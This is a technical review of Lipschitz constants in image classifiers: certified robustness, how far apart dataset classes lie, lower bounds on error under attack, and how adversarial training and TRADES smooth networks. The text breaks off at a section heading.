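# Lipschitz constants and the capacity cost of smoothness in robust neural networks

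## What a Lipschitz constant measures, and what capacity means here

A neural network that classifies images maps pixel values to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two inputs. In machine learning, the constant matters mainly for robustness. When it is small, the scores change slowly as the image changes, so if the correct class leads by a clear margin, no small change to the image can alter the prediction.

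Networks with a small, provable Lipschitz constant have tended to be less accurate than ordinary ones. Much of the research on this gap is about whether smooth and accurate classifiers exist for real images, whether networks of practical size can represent them, and how much of the accuracy loss comes from the way engineers enforce smoothness.

### Adversarial examples

Interest in the question began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network output a chosen wrong class. They succeeded for every network and image they tried, and the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy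 to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left about half of the digits correctly classified.

A norm and a perturbation radius, usually written ε, define what counts as a small change. The l2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. An l-infinity radius of 8/255, the usual choice for small colour images, lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to eight of its 255 steps.

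The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts, where θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the training image x with label y. They approximated it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back inside the ball of radius ε if a step leaves it. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at radius 8/255. Adversarial training makes a network smoother around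 the data, but it doesn't prove that the network is robust, because the inner search may miss the worst perturbation.

### Global and local constants

A function f is L-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which this holds. The value depends on the norms on the two sides. Here both are l2 unless the text states otherwise.

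The global constant is the smallest L for which the inequality holds over the whole input space. The local constant at a point is the smallest L that works for all pairs of inputs within a stated distance of that point. The two can differ greatly. For example, f(x) = x² has no finite global constant on the real line because its slope grows without bound, but its local constant within 0.1 of x = 1 is 2.2.

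That 2.2 is the steepest slope in the interval, and in general the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope a function reaches. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), a review of the field, states that for a function with a single output on a convex domain, the constant equals the largest norm the gradient reaches. For a network with many outputs, the gradient's norm is replaced by the largest stretching factor of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives. Networks built from ReLUs (units that output max(0, x)) have kinks where no derivative exists, but a generalised gradient covers those points. If the attacker works in l-infinity, the gradient norm that matters for a single score is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, because the attacker can move every pixel by ε in its worst direction.

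A small gradient at a test image is little evidence that the network is robust near it, because the function may be flat there and steep a short distance away. A gradient-based attack that starts on the flat part finds no direction to follow, so the network looks more robust than it is. This is called gradient masking. The relevant quantity is therefore the largest slope over a whole neighbourhood, which is very hard to compute for a large network. Many experiments instead report an empirical local Lipschitz constant, which they estimate by searching for the steepest change in a small ball around each test point, much as an attack would, and averaging the results. Such a search can only underestimate the true value, so the estimate is useful for comparing networks but cannot certify that a network is robust.

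### How constants combine across layers

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed vector. Its l2 constant is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value, or the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The added vector shifts all outputs equally, so it doesn't affect the constant. In l-infinity, the constant is the largest sum of absolute values along any row of W. The ReLU has constant 1 in either norm.

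Layers then combine by multiplication. If g has constant L₁ and f has constant L₂, applying g stretches a difference between two inputs by at most L₁, and applying f stretches what comes out by at most L₂, so the composition f(g(x)) has constant at most L₁ · L₂. For a network of linear layers W₁, …, Wₙ with ReLUs between them this gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₙ‖

which is the layer-wise norm bound. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) calls this the simplest way to get a Lipschitz constant for a network, and it is cheap, since each factor needs only one matrix. It can also be large. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give a bound of 1,024. It is an upper bound only, and often a very loose one. Where a network adds two branches, the constants add as well, so a residual block, which returns x + φ(x), has constant at most 1 plus that of φ.

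The most common way to get a small bound is to hold every layer to a constant of at most 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The limit also applies to layers that people tend to forget, such as batch normalisation and attention. Batch normalisation divides each feature by its typical spread, so it multiplies a feature by a large factor when that spread is small. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, 2026) proves that in deep networks with batch normalisation layers, the constant can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1. Standard dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite global constant because its bound grows with the size of the input, as Luo and colleagues note.

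### From a margin to a guarantee

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gives a lower bound, for each input, on the size of the change an attacker needs to alter the decision. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) contains a short proof of the version most used with a global constant.

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, taken before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities, and let L be its l2 Lipschitz constant or any upper bound on it. Let t be the correct class. The margin M is the score of t minus the highest score of any other class. Now add a perturbation δ, and let a = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores. By the definition of L, ‖a‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. For any rival class i, the lead of t after the perturbation is

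F_t(x + δ) − F_i(x + δ) = F_t(x) − F_i(x) + a_t − a_i ≥ M − (|a_t| + |a_i|)

Two numbers whose squares sum to at most s² have absolute values that sum to at most √2 · s. So |a_t| + |a_i| ≤ √2 · ‖a‖ ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖, and the lead is at least M − √2 · L‖δ‖. It stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L)

No perturbation shorter than this can change the prediction. The factor √2 accounts for the worst case, in which the attacker lowers the correct class's score and raises a competing class's score by equal amounts.

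If a network has L = 1 and an image has margin 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3 / 1.414 = 0.212. Papers on certified robustness commonly report results at l2 radii of 36/255 (0.141) and 72/255 (0.282), so this image is certified at the smaller radius but not at the larger, which requires a margin of 0.4. If the true constant is still 1 but the best bound we can compute is 10, the certified radius shrinks to 0.021 and the image is certified at neither, even though the network is just as robust.

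The margin alone does not measure robustness, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both M and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-bounded networks, gives an example from CIFAR-10. On one image, an ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an l2 norm of about 0.07 reduces it to zero. On the same image, a Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

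The proof also works with a local constant if the ball on which the constant holds is at least as large as the certified radius. A local constant never exceeds the global one, which never exceeds the layer-wise bound, so the radius certified from local information is at least as large as the radius from either global value. Obtaining a local certificate takes much more computation, however, while a global bound is computed once and then certifies each image with a single run of the network.

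### Robust accuracy and certified robust accuracy

Two numbers describe how robust a classifier is over a test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that measures it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, so that results from different groups are comparable. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. With the certificate above, this is the share of test images whose margin exceeds √2 · L · ε.

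The true share of images that no allowed perturbation can fool lies between the two. A better attack can lower robust accuracy, and a tighter bound on L can raise certified robust accuracy. (Brau and colleagues reserve the term "robust accuracy" for the true share itself, but leaderboards do not.) Computing the true share exactly is infeasible for large networks, because deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given radius is NP-complete. The image with margin 0.3 and an overestimated constant of 10 illustrates the gap. Every attack on it at radius 36/255 would fail, but it would not count toward certified robust accuracy.

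### Why l2 and l-infinity results do not compare

Most work on adversarial training reports l-infinity results, and most work on Lipschitz certificates reports l2 results. Radii such as 8/255 in l-infinity and 36/255 in l2 cannot be compared directly because they describe balls of very different shapes.

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An attacker with an l-infinity radius of 8/255 can change every value by 0.0314, which produces a perturbation with an l2 length of 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74. That is between four and twelve times the l2 radii that certificates usually cover, which range from 0.141 to 0.424. However, neither the l-infinity ball nor the l2 ball contains the other, because an l2 radius of 0.141 allows an attacker to change a single colour value by 36/255, which exceeds the l-infinity limit of 8/255.

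An l2 certificate does imply a guarantee in l-infinity, but one has to divide by √3072, about 55.4, and little is left.

| l2 radius | As a decimal | Margin needed if L = 1 | Implied l-infinity guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.65/255 |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 0.399 | 1.30/255 |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 0.599 | 1.95/255 |

Even the largest of these is less than a quarter of the standard 8/255. Tsuzuku and colleagues had the same problem on MNIST. Their network's median certified l2 radius was 1.02, which is large but translates to only 0.036 in l-infinity. They conceded that a method built for that norm did better, with guarantees at 0.1 for more than 94% of examples. A certified accuracy of 60% at 36/255 in l2 and a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 in l-infinity would therefore measure robustness to different threats, and the second threat is harder in most respects.

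### Capacity

Capacity here means the range of functions that a network can represent. Researchers usually vary it by changing the width (the number of units per layer), the depth or the number of parameters. Capacity is not the same as parameter count, because a limit on the Lipschitz constant shrinks the range of functions without removing any parameters.

Mądry and colleagues gave a geometrical reason to expect robustness to need more capacity than plain accuracy. A straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the small squares around each point, which are the l-infinity balls in two dimensions. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend, and a network needs more units to represent the bends. Consistent with this, very small networks that they trained against PGD attacks predicted one fixed class for every image, although the same networks learned to classify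 well from clean images.

Explicit limits on the Lipschitz constant have a similar effect. Learning theorists measure the richness of a class of functions by how well its members can fit random labels (its Rademacher complexity), and Luo and colleagues explain that the standard bounds on this quantity scale with the Lipschitz constant. A small constant therefore helps prevent overfitting but can also make the training data harder to fit. The training method of Tsuzuku and colleagues adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, so the loss stays high until the margin is large enough to certify radius c. They note that if c is extremely large, the best the network can do is become a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless. Underfitting appears well before that extreme. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that Lipschitz-certified models often fail to fit even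 CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same small size as CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

A smoothness constraint could reduce accuracy for any of three reasons. A smooth and accurate classifier may exist, but the network may be too small to represent it. The network may be large enough, but the layer-wise bound may exclude the right function because the product of the norms exceeds the limit even though the function's true constant does not. Or images of different classes may lie too close together for any such classifier to exist. The margin certificate's radii for two images of different classes cannot sum to more than the distance between them, since otherwise some point between them would need both labels. Certifying both at 36/255 therefore requires an l2 distance of at least 0.282.

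## How far apart image classes are, and what that implies

Robustness would necessarily reduce accuracy if many images of different classes were closer together than twice the perturbation radius. Measurements on the usual benchmarks rule this out for the images in them, but are much weaker evidence about images in general.

### Distances in four datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart. They examined MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes drawn from ImageNet). For every training and test image, they measured the l-infinity distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset's training and test images, next to the usual attack radius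 ε.

| Dataset | ε | Smallest distance, training to training | As a multiple of 2ε | Smallest distance, test to training | As a multiple of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 0.812 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 3.4 | 0.220 | 3.5 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 1.5 | 0.110 | 1.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 18 | 0.224 | 22 |

All eight distances exceed 2ε. SVHN is the closest case, at about 1.5 times. Restricted ImageNet looks safest, largely because its customary radius is so small. (Yang and colleagues summarise the result as a separation of three to seven times the radius, but they divide by ε, and two images must be 2ε apart to be safe from each other.)

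The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only after some data cleaning. One SVHN image appears twice in the training set, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5, so its distance to the nearest other class is zero. The next closest pair is noisy, and one of its images is clearly mislabeled. Removing three of the 73,257 examples raises the minimum distance between classes to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, three images appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two more are very noisy. No classifier can be right on both copies of an image that appears under two labels, but these problems affect only a handful of images.

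Two images are far apart in l-infinity distance if they differ greatly in even one colour value. The CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 means that any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in at least one of their 3,072 colour values. Two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ that much in at least one value.

Yang and colleagues also assigned the labels at random as a control. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell to 0.231 on MNIST, 0.125 on CIFAR-10, 0.012 on SVHN and zero on Restricted ImageNet, which contains duplicates. They conclude that real classes are better separated than random ones, which is true of the minimum distances. However, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 minimums are still above 2ε, and the average distance on CIFAR-10 was almost the same with random labels (0.476) as with real ones (0.479). So CIFAR-10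 with random labels also passes the separation test at 8/255, although no classifier could learn to predict random labels on new images.

### From separation to a smooth and accurate classifier

The measurements matter because of a theorem that Yang and colleagues prove alongside them: if a data distribution is r-separated, some classifier is correct on every example and stays correct under every perturbation of size up to r. The proof constructs it. Let Xᵢ be the set of all images that belong to class i, and let dist(x, Xᵢ) be the distance from x to the nearest of them. Each class gets the score

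fᵢ(x) = dist(x, Xᵢ) / r

and the classifier predicts the class with the lowest score.

Each score has Lipschitz constant 1/r because of the triangle inequality. For any inputs x and x′, dist(x′, Xᵢ) is at most dist(x, x′) + dist(x, Xᵢ), and the same holds with x and x′ exchanged. Moving from x to x′ therefore changes the distance to any class by at most dist(x, x′), and it changes each score by at most dist(x, x′) / r.

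Now take an image x of class y. Its own score f_y(x) is 0, because x is itself a member of X_y. Every other class is at least 2r away, so every other score is at least 2. An attacker who moves x by at most r can raise f_y by at most 1 and lower any other score by at most 1. For every wrong class j this gives

f_j(x′) ≥ f_j(x) − 1 ≥ 1 ≥ f_y(x′)

and the prediction stays y, with a tie possible only at the very edge of the ball. On CIFAR-10, r would be half of 0.212, or 0.106. An attack of radius 8/255 could then move each score by at most 0.30, and the gap of 2 would shrink to 1.4 at worst.

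Yang and colleagues state the theorem for a local Lipschitz constant, within distance r of each example. But the triangle inequality holds for any two points in the input space, so each score of their function has a global Lipschitz constant of 1/r. Separation therefore gives no reason to expect a globally smooth classifier to be less accurate than one that is smooth only near the data. If global bounds reduce accuracy in practice, the loss comes from what networks can represent and learn.

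The construction also resembles the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. But Xᵢ contains every possible image of class i, while a training set contains only some of them. Yang and colleagues note that the two classifiers are the same only when the sample is infinite or the full extent of each class is known.

To check that ordinary networks can represent a similar function, they trained standard architectures with the test images included in the training data, which they concede is an unfair advantage. Under attack at the radii in the table, these networks classified 99.98% of MNIST, 99.90% of SVHN and 99.99% of CIFAR-10 correctly. This shows that such networks can represent a function that is robust on nearly all the images in each dataset at once. It does not show whether training would produce a network that is robust on images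 it has never seen.

### A separated sample from an overlapping distribution

The theorem is about a distribution, but the table describes only samples. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025), a theoretical paper on networks that memorise data robustly, defines the separation constant of a dataset as half the smallest l2 distance between differently labelled points. It notes that this constant is always positive, as it must be for any finite set of distinct points. The constant is therefore informative only relative to the attack radius, and it can only fall as the sample grows. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that samples may not reflect the distribution, but argue that if two classes do come close somewhere, the close images must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

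The standard counterexample to this argument shows why that answer is weaker than it looks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a distribution on which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. As Yang and colleagues describe it, each example has one strong feature, which equals the class label (+1 or −1) except for a small probability of having the wrong sign. The other features are weak, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean +r for one class and −r for the other.

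Suppose there are 1,000 independent weak features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.1 or −0.1 depending on the class. One weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so its sign gives the correct class more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity radius of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2, which gives the weak features of one class the same distribution as those of the other. A classifier that uses the average is then wrong more than 99.9% of the time. To withstand this attack, a classifier has to ignore the weak features and use only the strong one, which lowers its accuracy because it makes an error whenever the strong feature has the wrong sign.

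Yang and colleagues give two reasons why this does not carry over to images. First, the distribution is not r-separated. The strong feature is sometimes wrong and Gaussians extend without limit, so examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. Second, the conflict requires an attack radius of at least 2r, but the radii in image experiments are far smaller than the separation r.

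The first reason is true of the distribution, but their own separation test would not detect it. In the example with 1,000 weak features, two points from opposite classes lie within 2 of each other only if all 1,000 features agree to within 2, which has a probability below one in 10⁷⁰. In a sample of any realistic size, the smallest distance between opposite classes would therefore be above 2, five times the 0.4 needed for robustness to an attacker with radius 0.2. Both the sample and fresh test examples would pass the test by a wider margin than CIFAR-10 does, yet no classifier is both highly accurate and robust on the distribution.

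The second reason involves two different quantities, both written r. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, r is the shift in the mean of a single weak feature, while in the image measurements it is half the smallest distance between two examples. A radius can be small compared with the distance between images and still be large compared with the weak signals that a classifier relies on. The table therefore shows that the benchmark images do not force a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues go further and call the trade-off "not intrinsic" for image classification. That conclusion requires the additional assumption, which they state, that the datasets represent the full extent of each class.

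### The lowest possible error under attack

Separation is a yes-or-no property, so one mislabelled duplicate is enough to rule it out. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) instead quantified the lowest error under attack that any classifier could reach on two equally common classes, whatever its size or training.

Their reasoning begins with pairs. If an image of class A and an image of class B are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can make them identical, and a classifier can be right on only one of them. Now pair up the two classes, one image from each, so that as many pairs as possible are within 2ε. Each such pair costs at least one error. Optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to match one distribution to another, turns this into an exact formula. Let a pair cost 0 if the attacker can make its members identical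 and 1 otherwise, and let C be the lowest average cost of any pairing. Then

lowest possible error under attack = (1 − C) / 2

With 2,000 images per class and at most 100 pairs within the attacker's reach, C is 0.95 and the lowest possible error is 2.5%, or 100 errors in 4,000 images. A duplicate image with two labels adds one error to this count, so it does not need to be deleted.

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the formula to classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images per class. In l-infinity, the bound was almost always zero. On CIFAR-10 it rose above zero only for radii beyond 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Defences of the time had shown robust classification only up to about 0.1. Yang and colleagues cite this result and a similar calculation by Pydi and Jog in support of their own conclusion.

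In l2, Bhagoji and colleagues compared the bound with networks they trained on PGD attacks. The networks did worse than the bound at every radius where training worked, and the gap grew with the radius, most of all on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet CIFAR-10's classes are better separated than those of the other two datasets, in the sense that an attacker needs a much larger radius to reduce the best possible accuracy to chance.

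Like separation in a sample, a bound of zero on a sample does not show that the whole distribution can be classified robustly. A sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues would also give zero. When the distribution is known, the formula gives the true minimum robust error. Bhagoji and colleagues solved it for two Gaussian classes with opposite means, where a linear classifier is optimal. If the features are independent and equally noisy, an l-infinity attacker can make every feature whose mean is smaller than ε useless, so the best classifier depends on the radius. The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in this setting comes from the data distribution and does not depend on the network or the training method.

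*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related bounds from the high-dimensional geometry of each class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) covers more than two classes, extends the calculation to training losses such as cross-entropy, and applies it to the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 in both l2 and l-infinity. The lowest possible risk necessarily rises with the radius, but the curves for the two distances have clearly different shapes. With 50 images per digit, the test illustrates the method but is too small to settle how close the digit classes are to one another.

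*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three classes. An attacker can make classes 1 and 2 indistinguishable, while class 3 is too far from both to be attacked. A classifier can do no better than guess between the first two, which make up two thirds of the data, so the lowest possible error is 1/3. The paper uses this example to prove that the lowest error is generally not a continuous function of the data. An attacker can make two images indistinguishable only if they are within 2ε of each other, so a tiny shift in where a class lies can make the lowest error jump. This is another reason for caution about estimates from a sample, at least where distances are near 2ε. None of the measured distances for CIFAR-10 are near it at 8/255.

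### Perturbed images that people no longer label as intended

The distance between dataset images is measured in pixel values, and an image can change its meaning to a human viewer without coming close to any other image in the dataset. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found evidence that this happens on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

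Their best network classified 73.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, which left 2,629 attacked images that fooled it. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, labelled each of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If people were right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

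Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters chose the original label or if one rater chose it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most raters chose the same wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to show any class clearly. Removing the invalid images from the benchmark raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

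This was a small study, and the researchers rated the images themselves. The attacks targeted one particular network, and a different network would have produced a different set of altered images. The researchers also note that the results do not measure how well people would do against attacks designed to fool human perception. Assuming perfect human accuracy on the other 7,371 images probably overstates how well people do by a little. Still, the researchers had separately fitted a formula for how robust accuracy grows with model and dataset size, and it also levelled off near 90%.

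The result is compatible with the separation measurements. No other-class image in the CIFAR-10 training set lies within 0.212 of a given training horse, but an attack can find a new image within 0.031 of it that most people would not call a horse. The classifier in Yang and colleagues' theorem would still label that image "horse", which the benchmark counts as robust even though most people would disagree. A classifier that agreed with most people would be marked wrong on the roughly 280 images that misled both them and the network, so its robust accuracy could not exceed about 97%. A score of 100% at 8/255 is therefore possible in principle, but it is the wrong target if the aim is to match human judgement.

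This problem is likely to be smaller at the much shorter l2 radii that Lipschitz certificates cover.

### Why a classifier that exists may be impossible to learn

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy gap to training methods, which in their experiments produced networks that either were too steep near the data or generalised poorly. Prach and Lampert (2024) offer a different explanation in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. They accept that robust and accurate classifiers exist for images, since people are accurate and small perturbations rarely mislead them, but they prove that such a classifier can exist and still take an enormous amount of data to learn.

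Their No Free Robustness theorem holds for any training set size n. For each n, there is a family of two-class problems with three properties:

1. For every problem in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
2. A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on unperturbed test data.
3. Any learning algorithm, averaged over the family and over training sets of size n, reaches a robust accuracy below 51%.

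The construction uses inputs with d = ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates. The first d − 1 coordinates are each +1 or −1 at random, so they pick out one corner of a hypercube. A function φ assigns a label, +1 or −1, to each corner, and each possible φ defines one problem in the family. The last coordinate is δ · φ, where δ is tiny, so this coordinate reveals the label only faintly.

The first two properties are easy to verify. A classifier with access to φ can round the first d − 1 coordinates to the nearest corner and look up the label, and no perturbation smaller than 1 changes the result. If only clean accuracy matters, an algorithm can use the sign of the last coordinate, which always gives the correct label.

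The third property holds because an attacker can set the last coordinate to zero with a perturbation of size δ. The learner must then know φ at the point's corner. If that corner appeared in the training set, the learner may remember its label. If not, the label is independent of everything the learner has seen, because φ could be any function, and the learner is right half the time. There are 2^(d−1) ≥ 64n corners, so the training set covers at most one in 64. The average error under attack is therefore at least 1/2 − 1/128, or about 49%. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, the construction needs only 23 coordinates, which give about 4.2 million corners. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them.

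Two examples with different labels are always at different corners, so they are at least 2 apart in l-infinity. The data are therefore separated with r = 1, and by the theorem of Yang and colleagues a robust classifier exists, but no algorithm can find it from n examples.

The labels in this family are arbitrary, so knowing the label of one corner doesn't help predict the next. Images of cats, however, have a great deal in common. The theorem proves that learning can fail even when a robust classifier exists, but it leaves open whether this happens for photographs. Prach and Lampert looked for signs of the same structure in CIFAR-10 by splitting the images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the data vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 components hold about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network trained on them alone reached about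 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components hold 72% of the variance, but a standard network trained on them alone reached only 43%.

They then combined the 16 strongest components with the faint ones and left out those in between. A standard network reached 86% test accuracy on this data. A 1-Lipschitz network certified 35% of the test images at an l2 radius of 36/255, compared with 62% when it had all the components. In this data, as in the hypercube, the strong features generalise badly and the features that generalise well are too faint for a robust classifier to use. The full images show this problem less severely because the components in between are both strong enough and informative enough to help.

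Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the training data needed for robustness. If inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1 and some classifier is robust at l-infinity radius δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉^d training examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% average robust accuracy at radius δ/2. With that many examples, nearly every test point has a training point of its own class within δ, and every point of another class is at least 2δ away. For d = 3,072 the number is far larger than any real dataset, but real images do not fill the pixel space. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 images behave as if they had about 28 dimensions, based on how nearest-neighbour distances shrink as the dataset grows. Even so, bringing typical nearest neighbours to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Networks generalise far better than nearest neighbours,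 and in the same experiments each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points to certified robust accuracy.

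## How adversarial training lowers local Lipschitz constants

Adversarial training produces networks that are far smoother around the data than ordinary training does, even though its objective contains no Lipschitz constant.

### Why training on attacks shrinks the gradient

Close to an image x, the loss is roughly linear, so a perturbation δ changes it by about g · δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The best l-infinity attack moves each value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which adds ε · |gᵢ| for value i. Adding these up gives

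max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + ε · ‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁ is the l1 norm of the gradient. Suppose the 3,072 partial derivatives of a CIFAR-10 image have an average absolute size of 0.01. No single pixel value matters much, but ‖g‖₁ is 30.7, and an attack at radius 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96.

Adversarial training minimises the expected worst-case loss, which also pushes down the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) states that the expected worst-case loss equals the ordinary loss, plus the radius ε times the expected size of this gradient, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than ε. Many people instead train on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the gradient penalty then has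 weight ε/2, because only half of the objective involves the attack.

For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the attack lowers the score by exactly ε · ‖w‖₁ on every image, and ‖w‖₁ is also the classifier's Lipschitz constant for l-infinity perturbations. Adversarial training therefore essentially penalizes the Lipschitz constant, as *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows for the logistic loss.

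In a neural network, the gradient of the loss and the slope of the class scores are different things. With the usual cross-entropy loss,

g = Jᵀ(p − y)

where J is the Jacobian of the scores, p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient is small if J is small, which means that the network is smooth at x. But it is also small if p is close to y, which only means that the network is confident and correct at x. Multiplying all scores by ten makes J ten times larger, yet it can shrink g on a correctly classified image. Adversarial training closes this loophole only if the attack reaches the places where the confident prediction breaks down.

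### Where the approximation fails

The linear formula ignores curvature. According to *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), the error for a smooth loss is on the order of ε² times the loss's largest curvature. This error can matter even though ε² is only 0.001 at ε = 8/255. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 input values by ε has a squared l2 length of 3.0, so a curvature of 1 in that direction adds 1.5 to the loss.

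ReLU networks have a further problem, because their gradient can jump at a kink. If the loss is flat for the first 0.01 of a perturbation and then rises with a slope of 50, the formula predicts no increase, but the loss increases by 1.05 at a radius of 0.031.

This is why the number of attack steps during training matters. A single-step attack computes the gradient once, at the clean image, so it relies entirely on the linear approximation. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) identifies this reliance as the weakness of single-step training. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can find steep regions away from the clean image, which training then flattens too.

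*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves this for attacks that maximise the change in the scores, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖. The proof assumes a ball around x so small that no ReLU switches on or off inside it, which makes the network exactly linear there. Repeated gradient steps are then equivalent to the power method, which finds a matrix's largest stretching factor by applying the matrix repeatedly. Here the matrix is the Jacobian, and its largest stretching factor is the local Lipschitz constant. Training against such an attack therefore penalises the local constant at each training image.

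A single gradient step is one round of the power method, which usually gives a poor estimate of the steepest direction. The same work uses this to explain why single-step training and penalties on the input gradient protect less well against iterative attacks. But the equivalence is exact only inside one linear region, and a ball of radius 8/255 can contain many.

### How TRADES penalises output change

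Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct method, TRADES, in 2019. Its objective is

minimise the average of [ loss(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss on clean images. The right-hand term uses the network's own output at x as the target for its output at x′ and does not use the label. If the network misclassifies an image, standard adversarial training pushes its outputs throughout the ball around that image toward the correct label, while the TRADES penalty only pushes the network to give the same answer throughout the ball. The parameter β controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and this consistency.

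At x′ = x, the output matches its target exactly, so the penalty is at its minimum and has zero slope. An attack must therefore start from a slightly displaced point to have a gradient to follow. For very small perturbations, the penalty grows roughly with the square of the change in output.

### How Yang and colleagues measured smoothness

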